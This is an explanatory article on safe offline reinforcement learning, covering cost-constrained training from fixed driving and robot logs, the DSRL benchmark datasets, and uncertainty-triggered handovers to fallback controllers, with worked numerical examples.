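# Safe offline reinforcement learning: training a policy under a cost limit from fixed data, and judging whether it is safe

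## The problem: earning reward under a cost limit, from recorded data only

Safe offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a rule for making decisions from a fixed set of recordings. The rule has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping cost, a separate measure of the harm it does, under a stated limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such rules by trial and error. Using only existing data is attractive where trial and error is expensive, slow or dangerous. *Learning from the Test* (2026), a paper on testing trained agents, gives healthcare, robotics and autonomous driving as examples.

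### A car that learns from driving logs

Suppose a controller has to learn to drive a simulated car from a thousand recorded drives. The state is the information the controller has at a given moment, which here consists of the car's speed, its position in the lane, and its distance to the vehicles around it. The action is what the car does next, here one number for steering and one for throttle or brake. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. An episode is one drive from start to finish, and a trajectory is its step-by-step record.

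Each step also has two scores. The reward is higher the more progress the car makes. The cost is a non-negative number that measures harm or rule-breaking. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses nine driving tasks of this sort in a simulator called MetaDrive, one for each combination of three levels of road difficulty and three traffic densities. In these tasks, the cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

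An action's immediate reward and cost are not enough to judge it. Braking loses a little progress now but may prevent a crash four seconds later, so the learner needs to estimate an action's later effects. Many methods do this with a critic, a learned function that takes a state and an action and predicts the total future reward or cost if the car takes that action and then follows a given policy. A reward critic predicts reward, and a cost critic predicts cost.

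### Reward, cost and the limit

The standard model for this task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. Liu and colleagues define a CMDP as having six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state, a reward function, a cost function, and a distribution over starting states. Without the cost function, it is an ordinary Markov decision process.

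Write R(τ) for the total reward along a trajectory τ, and C(τ) for its total cost. The problem is then to find the policy π that does the following:

maximise E[R(τ)], subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

E is the average over all episodes that π would produce. The cost limit κ is the largest acceptable total cost per episode.

Combining the two scores into one by subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward is simple but has a problem. To illustrate it, consider three policies with invented numbers and a cost limit of 10.

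| Policy | Total reward | Total cost | Score with weight 1 | Score with weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive carefully | 60 | 8 | 52 | −4 |
| Drive fast | 100 | 40 | 60 | −220 |

A weight of 1 selects the fast policy, whose cost is four times the limit, and a weight of 8 selects the policy that keeps the car parked. Any weight between 1.25 and 7.5 would have selected the careful policy, but the engineer can't know that range without the whole table, which training was supposed to find. Liu and colleagues describe the same two failures in practice, policies that are too risky or too conservative, and attribute them to the difficulty of combining reward and cost in a single objective.

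*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, every penalty weight has a matching limit with the same best policies, and every limit has a matching weight. One condition is that the learner may mix policies at random. Without mixing, there may be no right weight. If the careful policy in the table had earned 15 instead of 60, no weight would have selected it, although it would still have been the best single policy within the limit. The practical reason to keep the cost separate is that people can debate a limit in advance, in meaningful units such as seconds off the road, while the right weight depends on a trade-off that nobody yet knows. The search for weights also grows quickly with the number of costs, since trying every combination of ten weights for each of two costs takes a hundred training runs.

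Le and colleagues encountered this in a car-racing game. From about 1,500 recorded runs, they trained a policy to finish the track quickly under two limits, one on braking and one on distance from the centre of the lane. They set each limit at 75% of what a fast policy trained without limits had incurred. Their method, which adjusts the weights during training, broke the braking limit for the first few rounds and then met both limits at a speed comparable to that of the policy trained without limits. They then gave the same weights to a method that trains once with each weight fixed. The resulting policy drove well but did not meet the limits, and small changes in the weights changed its behaviour sharply. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of fixing the weights, because the fixed-weight method also used a different learning algorithm with a simpler policy. Still, the sensitivity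 to the weight is what we would expect from the table above.

### Learning without trying

An engineer with a live simulator can correct a badly chosen weight on the cost by running the policy, measuring its cost, adjusting the weight and training again. This isn't possible in the offline setting, because the learner has a fixed dataset and can't collect more. Each step in the dataset records a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state.

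The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. It is often a mixture, such as some cautious drivers, some aggressive ones and perhaps an old autopilot, and the learner usually does not know what it was. Even DSRL, a collection of simulated datasets that much of the field uses for testing, records only what the car observed, what it did and what happened as a result at each step, not how likely the behaviour policy was to choose that action. The recorded drivers may also have been unsafe, so copying them is not enough. Le and colleagues explicitly allow data from policies that break the limits. Such data can be useful because a log without a single crash holds little information about what leads to one.

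Checking a finished policy is also hard. Le and colleagues point out that one can check a limit on an ordinary classifier by running the training data through it and counting the relevant outputs. But a driving policy changes which states come next. If the new policy turns left where every recorded driver went straight, the rest of the recording doesn't show what would have followed. The engineer therefore has to estimate the policy's cost from other policies' data, a problem known as off-policy evaluation. The training method needs the same estimate in every round to determine whether its penalty is too weak or too strong.

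These estimates are only as good as the data near the actions the policy chooses. Suppose that every driver in the log brakes when a truck ahead stops suddenly. Swerving onto the hard shoulder is then an out-of-distribution action, meaning one that the dataset rarely or never shows in that state. The swerve might be safe, or there might be a ditch. A critic will produce an estimate either way, and if the log lacks the action, no recorded outcome can correct that estimate. With a simulator, the learner could try the swerve and find out, but offline it can't. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes some policies trained offline breaking the cost limit once they are in use, and others being needlessly cautious.

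Coverage is a broader notion that describes how well the dataset contains the states and actions a given policy would visit. It depends on the policy, so the same thousand drives may cover a cautious policy thoroughly and a fast one hardly at all. A sequence of actions can also lead outside the data even when each action looks ordinary. For example, a policy that steers slightly further right than the recorded drivers at every step soon has the car in a part of the road where none of them drove.

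Le and colleagues measure this with the concentration coefficient. It is roughly the largest ratio, over all pairs of state and action, between how often any sequence of policies could bring the car to that pair and how often the data contains it. They guarantee that, with high probability, the trained policy will exceed each limit by no more than certain error terms, one of which grows with the square root of this coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, the guarantee gives no bound. They also describe a problem like a combination lock, where only one exact sequence of actions leads to the goal. In that problem the coefficient can grow without bound, and the number of samples needed for learning grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

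The coefficient stays finite if, for example, the world is random enough and the behaviour policy takes every action in every state with at least some minimum probability. No log of real driving meets this condition, because people do not steer into barriers to collect data, and the reason for working offline is to avoid such experiments. The data needed to settle whether a doubtful action is safe therefore tends to be missing, because nobody was willing to collect it.

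### A limit on the average, and a limit in every state

The E in front of C(τ) makes κ a limit on the average cost per episode, so a single episode can exceed it. For example, suppose a car picks between two of the policies in the table before each trip, driving fast with probability one quarter and otherwise staying parked. Its average cost is 10, which meets the limit exactly, even though each fast trip costs 40.

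The method of Le and colleagues actually returns such a mixture. It keeps the policies from all its training rounds and draws one at the start of each episode, though they add that a user can instead pick the single policy with the best estimates. In a smaller test, an agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid of ice with holes in it, and falling into a hole costs 1. They set the limit at 0.1, so a policy counts as satisfying the constraint even if the agent falls in about one time in ten.

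Limiting the average cost makes sense for fuel, brake wear or lateness, but not for hitting pedestrians. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names the main stricter forms that researchers have proposed. A chance constraint bounds the probability that the cost goes over the limit. An almost-sure constraint requires every episode to stay within the limit, except for events of probability zero. An anytime constraint applies to the running total at every step, so a car cannot exceed the limit early and make up for it later. The paper gives the example of a vehicle that needs several constraints at once: an anytime limit on fuel so that it reaches its destination, an average limit on carbon dioxide, and a chance constraint on wear and tear.

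The strictest kind of limit is meant to hold in every state, allowing no violation now or later. It cannot hold in all of them, because in some states a violation is already unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour three metres behind a stopped truck will hit it whatever action it takes. A method that enforces this kind of limit therefore has to work out which states are feasible, meaning that some policy can still avoid every future violation from there, and keep the car in those states.

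The choice also affects whether Bellman's principle holds. Most critics rely on this principle, which is that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can leave only one optimal policy, and that this policy can violate the principle. Limits on each individual path do not have this drawback. Intuitively, under a limit on the average, what the car may do on one road depends on what it would have done on the roads it did not take.

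Most published work, like the CMDP objective above, limits the average cost. When someone calls a policy safe, it helps to know which kind of limit they mean before asking how well the policy meets it.

### From network control to a shared test bed

The theory of CMDPs predates the interest in learning from logs. Altman (1998) studied CMDPs with total expected cost using linear programming and Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on cost. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is the standard book on the subject. It covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which minimises one cost while keeping others under limits. These methods need a complete description of how the system behaves and a state space small enough for a linear program. Later work removed the first requirement by letting the learner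 explore, which is impossible with only a log.

In 2019, Le and colleagues studied constrained learning from a fixed batch of data, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They contributed a formulation of the problem, a training method and a way to estimate a policy's cost from recordings of other policies. Other methods followed, but each group tested on its own data. D4RL, the common offline collection at the time, recorded rewards but set no safety limits, so there was little basis for comparing constrained methods.

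Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) addressed that with three software packages. FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning) trains policies under cost limits by ordinary trial and error in simulation, and its role in the suite is to produce policies whose behaviour is worth recording. DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) holds the recordings, 38 datasets from three families of simulated tasks, with cost in a field of its own. OSRL (Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning) contains the algorithms that learn from them. There are eight:

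| Algorithm | Family | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | Q-learning (choosing actions with critics) | Stay near recorded actions; adapt a penalty on cost |
| BEAR-Lag | Q-learning | The same plan, with a different way of staying near the data |
| CPQ | Q-learning | Treat unfamiliar actions as costly |
| COptiDICE | Distribution correction | Reweight recorded steps towards those a good policy within the limit would visit |
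| CDT | Sequence modelling | Predict the action that goes with a requested reward and cost |
| BC-All | Imitation | Copy all the data |
| BC-Safe | Imitation | Copy only trajectories within the limit |
| BC-Frontier | Imitation | Copy high-reward trajectories |

The benchmark paper reports results for all of these except BC-Frontier. The library also includes trained policies for the datasets, which saves newcomers a lot of computing. The original experiments took more than 50,000 CPU hours and 800 GPU hours.

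Liu and colleagues promised regular maintenance, but there is little sign of it for OSRL. *Elegant implementations of offline safe RL algorithms in PyTorch*, the library's index entry on Ecosyste.ms, lists its creation in April 2023 and its latest code change on 13 September 2024. The entry dates from that month, so there may be later changes. A separate, undated Ecosyste.ms count lists four reported issues and no proposed code changes over the preceding year. The packaged version is still 0.1.0, which accounted for all 291 downloads, including automated ones, in a recent quarter of 2026, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *osrl-lib*. It seems fair to treat OSRL as a reference copy of the methods of 2023, which is good for reproducing the original baselines but lacks newer methods.

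The datasets have aged better because recordings need less upkeep than code. DSRL has also had only one packaged release, but researchers still use it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) and *DexDICE* (2026), both from November, run their tests on DSRL. *DexDICE* covers all 38 tasks in a re-curated version of the data.

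## Choosing between a cost constraint and a switch triggered by uncertainty

Most algorithms in OSRL deal with cost only during training, so nothing supervises the policy once it is driving the car. An engineer could instead add a monitor that checks, at every step, how reliable the learned models are in the current situation. If they are too unreliable, a more cautious controller takes over. This design is called uncertainty-triggered switching, and the cautious controller is called the fallback policy. The fallback can be a human, a simple rule such as braking to a stop, or another learned policy.

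A cost constraint responds to expected harm, which a cost critic predicts. A switch triggered by uncertainty responds to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than from randomness in the world. Expected harm can be high where epistemic uncertainty is low, and vice versa. For example, a driving log with thousands of passes through a blind junction might show that one pass in fifty ends in a collision. Expected harm there is high, but epistemic uncertainty is low because there is plenty of data. In an empty car park that appears nowhere in the log, epistemic uncertainty is high, but there is little to hit.

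| | Cost constraint | Uncertainty-triggered switch |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Expected future cost | Lack of data about the current state and action |
| Acts | During training | At every step in use |
| Needs | A recorded cost and a limit | An uncertainty estimate, a threshold and a safe fallback policy |
| Can promise | Average cost within the limit, if the cost estimates are right | A handover in unfamiliar situations, if the uncertainty estimate is right |

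A switch triggered by uncertainty can be used even when the log doesn't record a cost. But without a cost, it can't tell which of the situations that are familiar from the data are dangerous and which are safe.

### Three actions and a limit of 10

Suppose the car can incur at most 10 more units of cost in this episode and can choose among three actions. The engineer has trained several cost critics separately on the same log. The predicted cost is the average of the critics' estimates, and the disagreement is how far apart those estimates are. High disagreement usually means the log has few similar examples.

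| Action | Reward | Predicted cost | Disagreement | Cost plus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

A constraint on predicted cost rules out A and selects B, which has a higher reward than C. But B's predicted cost of 6 comes from critics whose estimates differ widely, so its true cost could easily be above 10.

A policy that maximizes only reward, with a switch that hands over control when disagreement exceeds 5, proposes A. Disagreement on A is only 1, so the switch correctly stays off, and the car executes A even though all the critics predict roughly the same violation.

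A constraint on the sum of predicted cost and disagreement selects C, the only action with a total under 10. C earns 2 units less reward than B, which may have been harmless. The result depends on how much weight the disagreement gets. At half weight, B's total is exactly 10, and B is selected again.

One could also train the policy under a constraint on predicted cost and then add the switch. The policy would choose B, and the disagreement of 8 would trigger a handover to the fallback policy. The fallback's action might be better or worse than C, because the switch only blocks B and doesn't search for the best remaining action.

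### Switching on predicted risk

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, built a switch that reacts to predicted harm, so it could have stopped action A. Their system has a task policy, which learns only to maximise reward, and a recovery policy, which learns only to reduce risk. A safety critic decides between them. In their setting, the cost is 1 when the robot breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at the first violation. The critic learns the following relation:

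Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is the cost in state s, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the robot is breaking a rule, the risk Q is 1. Otherwise, Q is the expected risk at the next step multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount determines how early the switch reacts. With γ at 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in 20 steps gives a risk of about 0.12. Raising γ gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that very high values spread the predicted risk so widely that safe and dangerous states became hard to tell apart.

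At each step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot executes an action from the recovery policy instead. Control returns to the task policy as soon as it proposes an action within the threshold.

The task policy keeps learning by trial and error. If it proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy steers away, the system stores the proposed action, rather than the steering, with the outcome of the recovery, so that the task policy can learn what its own proposal led to. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

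The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on offline data that deliberately includes many violations. To record them, the researchers steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle, or added noise to a robot arm's movements near a stack of blocks. The recordings don't have to show the task being done well. For the block task, the researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good results. Ordinary driving logs contain few violations, so someone would have to collect them in a simulator or under close supervision.

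They compared the system with five methods that put the cost into the training objective or the reward, including one with an adaptive Lagrange multiplier. Four of the five used the same pretrained safety critic, so the comparison largely tests how to use a risk estimate. The system's ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation, and 3 times better on a surgical robot. The penalty methods were also more sensitive to their settings, which is similar to what Le and colleagues found with fixed weights.

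This is good evidence for switching while a robot learns by trial and error, but weaker evidence for offline learning. The researchers counted violations during training, and a policy that learns from a log commits none during training. In a more relevant test, they froze the critic and the recovery policy after the offline phase. Performance fell much less than when they skipped the offline phase, so most of the benefit of these two parts seems to come from recorded data.

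### Adding a second trigger for uncertainty

Recovery RL relies on a single risk estimate. If the critic assigns a low risk to an action unlike any in its data, the switch isn't triggered and the agent takes action B. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a critic that estimates both risk and its own uncertainty.

The critic is "evidential", meaning that it outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. There are four of them: m, ν, α and β. Squashing m into the range from 0 to 1 gives the predicted risk. The other three give the epistemic uncertainty:

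uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

Roughly, ν and α grow as evidence accumulates, and β reflects how much the training targets scatter. With β at 1, increasing ν from 1 to 10 and α from 2 to 6 reduces the uncertainty from 1 to 0.02. Training penalizes the network for outputting strong evidence where its prediction is far from the target.

An ensemble of separately trained critics can also estimate uncertainty, but it takes longer because several networks must run. On the real robot, the evidential critic took 2.6 milliseconds per estimate and the ensemble took 8.2. That robot acts ten times a second, so either is fast enough, but the difference would matter more if the robot had to act more often.

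The switch hands control to the recovery policy when either risk or uncertainty exceeds its threshold. The recovery policy learns entirely offline from recordings in which a human steers the robot away from near-failures, with 150 recordings for each simulated task and 200 for the real one. Its reward is the negative of the predicted risk, and an extra term keeps the policy close to what the human did. The task policy learns by trial and error, as in Recovery RL.

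Shithil and Liu tested the system on three robot-arm tasks. Two were in simulation: pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, and carrying a square nut to a peg. In the third, a real arm had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a motherboard. They counted the unsafe events during training:

| What triggers the switch | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
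| Risk, from an ordinary critic | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| Risk, from the evidential critic | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| Risk or uncertainty, from the evidential critic | 154 | 310 | 15 |

All three versions use the same recovery policy. Compared with the ordinary risk switch, the full system had 30.0% fewer unsafe events on the block task, 13.4% fewer on the nut task and 57.1% fewer on the USB task. The first two rows are nearly the same, so the improvement comes from the uncertainty trigger rather than better risk predictions. Final success rates also rose, from 68% to 83% on the USB task.

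They also tried uncertainty as the only trigger. Over the three tasks, the combined switch had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone therefore did worst, with about 695 events against 626 for risk alone. We would expect this from action A, since a robot can be familiar with a dangerous movement.

Even the best version averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour session on the real robot. Shithil and Liu say the system cannot guarantee zero violations because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

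### Setting the threshold

Unlike a cost limit, an uncertainty threshold has no everyday units. SEVI uses 0.45 for the USB task, a value that an engineer could not have chosen from knowledge of motherboards alone. The engineer has to calibrate the threshold using examples where the right decision is known.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, gives an unusually explicit procedure for combining both designs in a simulated controller of a local power network. The controller sets generators, batteries and transformers, and must keep voltages and line loads within limits. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier on the cost of breaking those limits. In use, a switch passes control to a conventional optimiser when an ensemble of critics gives predictions that differ too much about the outcome of the proposed action. The optimiser solves a simplified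 form of the network's equations to find the cheapest settings that respect the limits at that time step.

The calibration works as follows:

1. Set aside some states that played no part in training.
2. In each one, compare the controller's future cost and reward with those of a reference policy known to be good. Keep only the states where the controller does much worse.
3. Compute the controller's uncertainty in each of these bad states.
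4. Choose a tolerable share of misses, and set the threshold so that only this share of the bad states falls below it.

For example, with 200 bad states and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold would be near the 20th lowest uncertainty, and about 180 of those states would trigger a handover.

At that 10% tolerance, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the extra constraint cost in critical states. At 20%, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. It takes over this often because the procedure uses only bad states, so it controls how many of them the switch misses but doesn't limit false alarms. The procedure also requires a good reference policy, which someone working only from a log is unlikely to have. The miss rate applies only to situations similar to the calibration examples, which here were synthetic disturbances such as surges in demand and sudden losses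 of solar power.

Zhang also checked whether the uncertainty was related to harm. Simple novelty detectors, which measure how far a situation is from the training data, identified unusual episodes about as well as the critics' disagreement did, but they were much worse at identifying episodes with extra constraint cost. The rank correlation with that extra cost, where 1 would be a perfect match in order, was 0.46 for the critics' disagreement, which is only moderate, and at most 0.11 for the detectors. Unusual situations are often harmless, so a switch based on novelty alone may trigger at the wrong times.

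Other calibration methods control different errors. Shithil and Liu calibrated their thresholds on 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, so the thresholds reflect both misses and false alarms. Moving both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% on every task, but the effect on unsafe events would be more informative.

When failures are too rare to collect, the engineer can instead set how often the alarm triggers. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, had a simulated car brake to a stop whenever its uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. In familiar conditions, such a rule would trigger on roughly one step in ten, but the calibration doesn't show how many crashes it would prevent. The uncertainty they measured was also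 randomness in the outcome, not lack of data, so the rule reacts to things like blind corners. The share of successful crossings at busy junctions rose from about 74% to 76%, which is less than the variation between runs.

### A threshold inside training

An uncertainty threshold can also shape a policy during training, without a handover during deployment. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) do this in *MOReL* with a simulator learned from the log. They train four neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and measure disagreement as the largest distance between any two predictions. They compute this for every step in the log and set the threshold at the mean plus β standard deviations, where β is tunable. For instance, with a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.1 and β at 5, the threshold is 0.7.

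The policy then trains in the learned simulator. If it takes an action with disagreement above the threshold, the simulator moves it to an artificial state called HALT, which it can't leave and which carries a large penalty. The policy therefore learns to avoid the edge of the data. After training, it acts without the simulator, the threshold or a monitor, so no fallback takes over if it reaches an unfamiliar state.

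The halt state stops the policy from exploiting errors in the simulator. Kidambi and colleagues prove that the simulator can overstate a policy's true value by at most

2R · d / (1 − γ) + 2γR · α / (1 − γ)²

where rewards lie between −R and R, γ is the discount factor, d is the error in the distribution of starting states, and α is the largest error in the simulator's transition probabilities among the state-action pairs it counts as known. The square in the second term is there because small errors compound over many steps. With R at 1 and γ at 0.99, possible values run from −100 to 100. An α of just 0.01 makes the second term 198, nearly the whole range, so the bound says almost nothing. An α of 0.0001 makes it about 2.

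The method worked much better than this bound suggests. In the experiments, the simulator's estimates never substantially exceeded the true performance, and the method had the best score on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset. Without the halt state, policies for three of the four simulated robots often improved for a few hundred updates and then rapidly got worse. However, the researchers chose their settings by running policies in the real environment, here a standard physics simulator. Someone with only a log would have to choose β without running any policies there.

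*MOReL*'s cut-off is abrupt. In the example above, a disagreement of 0.69 carries no penalty, while 0.71 ends the episode. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this with MOPO, a similar method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a hard cut-off, ending simulated episodes at uncertain actions, but it gives zero reward from then on instead of a large penalty.

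MOReL tracks only reward, so it does nothing about action A. If we add a cost limit and HALT ends the episode with no further cost, a route that leaves the data after 3 units of cost seems safer than one that stays within the data and accumulates 8. The halt state therefore needs a high cost as well as a low reward. Cost critics should also err towards overestimating cost where data is missing.

### How switches fail

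The most basic failure occurs when the models are confidently wrong, because a switch reacts only to uncertainty that they detect. The members of an ensemble can all give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same log, with the same gaps. SEVI's critic, for example, flagged 82% of unsafe attempts in the familiar version of the USB task, but 57% after the researchers added distracting objects and moved the cables. An ordinary risk critic flagged 51% in the same conditions, so most of SEVI's advantage there came from fewer false alarms.

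Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022) also give a reason to be wary of evidential critics. In *Some Supervision Required*, their agent follows an existing policy when its critic is uncertain, in order to learn faster. They warn that evidential methods work well on fixed data but do not extend to the shifting data of reinforcement learning. A critic's training targets depend on its own changing predictions, so it can accumulate evidence for values that later turn out to be wrong. They did not test this claim, and Shithil and Liu have some evidence against it. The uncertainty of Shithil and Liu's critic fell steadily as they increased the training data for one failure region from 20 recordings to 200. A fixed log removes part of the problem because the recorded states don't change, but the targets still change as the policy improves. A sensible check is to withhold one kind of situation, such as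 rain or roundabouts, from training entirely and see whether it triggers the switch.

Another problem is that control can pass back and forth at every step when the uncertainty is close to the threshold. Changing drivers halfway through a lane change may be less safe than keeping either one throughout. Shithil and Liu saw repeated switching near the boundaries of failure early in training. Abouelazm and colleagues studied a remedy in their driving simulator, where a rule-based expert advises the car during training. Once uncertainty triggers the expert, it keeps control for five steps and then can't be triggered again for another five. At busy junctions, this raised success to 74%, from 67% when the expert advised for one step at a time. But when advice was available for up to 75% of training, success fell to 64%, below the 67% of a car trained without the expert, which the researchers attribute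 to over-reliance on its advice.

Only half of this remedy suits a finished policy. Keeping the fallback in control for several steps makes sense, but a period in which the car can't switch to the fallback could leave it without one when it is most needed. It would be safer to hand control back only once the uncertainty has fallen well below the level that triggered the switch.

The fallback itself may also be unsafe. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining violations occurred. The critic had predicted the danger correctly, but the recovery policy could not avoid it. They find this encouraging because the same warning could be used to call a human. That works for a slow robot arm, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres for every second the human takes to understand the situation.

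A fallback must be safe from the states in which it takes over. Braking to a stop is fine on an empty road but dangerous in front of a speeding truck. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) uses one policy to drive the robot to a stable, safe condition and another to keep it there, which gives the engineer two concrete things to test. Shields also check, before each action, that such a backup would still work afterwards.

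Another weakness of learned fallbacks is that the uncertainty trigger fires where data is scarce, and a recovery policy trained on 200 recordings may have no data there either. A fallback that doesn't depend on the log is more credible in those states. Zhang's optimiser relies on the physics of the network, so an unusual pattern of demand does not invalidate it. But it optimises only one time step at a time, so it won't save battery charge for the evening, and false sensor readings could corrupt its output as easily as the learned controller's.

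Finally, cost can accumulate through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose the limit is 10 per episode, and a switch compares the predicted remaining cost with 10 at every step. At the start the prediction is 9, so the car continues. Halfway through, it has incurred 6, and heavy traffic has raised the prediction for the rest of the trip to 8. The switch doesn't trigger because 8 is under 10, and the episode ends with a total cost of 14. Subtracting the cost so far from the limit fixes this, because the switch then compares 8 with 4 and triggers. CAPS, an offline learning method, switches between trained policies based on the cost limit rather than uncertainty.

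Small probabilities add up in the same way. A switch that allows a 1% chance of a crash at each step allows about a 70% chance of a crash over 120 independent steps. A critic that predicts all future risk, as in Recovery RL, reduces this problem, although less so when it discounts later risk. Uncertainty is harder to limit over a whole run, because small errors at every step can take the car into states the data doesn't cover even if no single step crosses the threshold.

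### When to use each, or both

A switch triggered by uncertainty helps only if some fallback controller is safe from the states where the handover would happen. Without one, the engineer has to rely on a constraint, with cost estimates that err on the high side where data is thin. Most policies trained on DSRL are in this position, because its datasets include a recorded cost but no fallback.

If a trustworthy fallback exists but the log doesn't record cost, a switch may be the only option. It should then include a separate check for known dangers, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, because a switch triggered by uncertainty alone would allow action A.

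If the log records costs and a sound fallback is available, there is a good case for using both a cost constraint and a switch. Training under the constraint makes the policy less likely to propose known violations, and the switch covers situations missing from the log. SEVI's results also favour triggering the switch on risk as well as uncertainty. The evidence is indirect for purely offline work, because the task policies in Recovery RL and SEVI, like Zhang's controller, all learned by trial and error.

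Before anyone relies on the combination, it is worth measuring how often the fallback takes over. If everyday operation looked like Zhang's test episodes, the optimiser would be running the power network most of the time, and the learned policy might add little. Frequent handovers in ordinary conditions suggest that the threshold is too low or that the log lacks situations that will regularly arise.

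## Checking the dataset and setting the cost limit

An engineer can find some of the gaps in a log before training a policy. A good first step is to draw a cost-reward plot, which shows each recorded episode as a point, with its total cost on the horizontal axis and its total reward on the vertical axis. A vertical line at the cost limit separates the episodes that met the limit from those that exceeded it.

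### Reading the plot

Suppose a small log contains ten drives with these invented totals:

| Drive | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 19 | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| Reward | 5 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 45 | 70 | 72 | 78 | 90 | 95 |

Only drives A to D stay within a cost limit of 10, and the highest reward among them is 38. All six drives over the limit earn more, up to 95. Liu and colleagues call such high-reward, high-cost episodes tempting, because a policy can learn from them to earn more by breaking the limit.

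With a limit of 20, seven drives qualify and the best earns 72. The other three earn only 6 to 23 more, so the learner gains less by violating the limit. It also has more good examples to learn from.

Moving the line across the plot shows roughly how much reward is lost at each limit. Raising the limit from 12 to 16 lifts the best recorded reward from 45 to 70, while raising it from 20 to 30 adds only 6. Whoever sets the limit may want to know this, even if they decide that a cost of 16 is unacceptable.

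A policy can meet the limit and still earn more than drive D's 38, the best recorded reward within it. Because κ applies to the average cost, a policy that drove like C half the time and like F the other half would have an average cost of 10 and an average reward of 50. A learner may also combine the good parts of different drives. But even 38 isn't guaranteed, since drive D may have been lucky.

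The plot also leaves out everything except the totals. A cost of 8 could come from one serious collision or from eight moments of slight speeding, and all ten drives could have taken place in dry weather. It helps to draw separate plots for the situations that matter, such as rain, night and heavy traffic, and check whether any has no points to the left of the line.

### What DSRL contains

DSRL's 38 datasets hold just over 75,000 episodes:

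| Simulator | Tasks | What the agent does | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, navigation and circling | 16 | A simple robot or car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles | 40,310 |
| SafetyGymnasium, velocity | 5 | Robots with two or more joints move forward under a speed limit | 11,399 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | A ball, car, drone or ant-like robot runs or circles | 14,498 |
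| MetaDrive | 9 | A car drives through traffic | 9,000 |

To collect the data, Liu and colleagues ran several of FSRL's algorithms, gradually raising or lowering the cost limit during training. They also kept the policies' actions fairly random to keep behaviour varied. They then merged the recordings and applied a density filter, which removes episodes from crowded regions of the cost-reward plot. The remaining episodes are spread broadly across the plot, from cautious to reckless.

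An ordinary industrial log is harder to learn from than DSRL. It usually comes from a few controllers or operators that behave similarly, so its points cluster together, often far from the limit someone now wants to impose. DSRL includes episodes from policies trained to earn reward under a limit, which are close to what the offline learner is supposed to produce. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) point out in *OASIS* that such near-optimal policies are rarely available for collecting data. DSRL also contains many violations, which harmed nobody because they happened in simulation. The simulator recorded a cost at every step, while a company may have to reconstruct costs from incident reports.

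After the density filter thins the data, the number of points in a region no longer reflects how often the original policies behaved that way. This doesn't matter for comparing algorithms, but it makes a plot of the filtered data unreliable for estimating accident rates.

### Making good data worse

DSRL comes with three filters that imitate the defects of real logs. One reduces the number of episodes. Another removes the episodes in a chosen region of the cost-reward plot. The third creates false outliers by relabelling a percentage of the high-cost episodes with a high reward and a cost below the limit. The filters are deterministic, so groups using the same settings get the same data.

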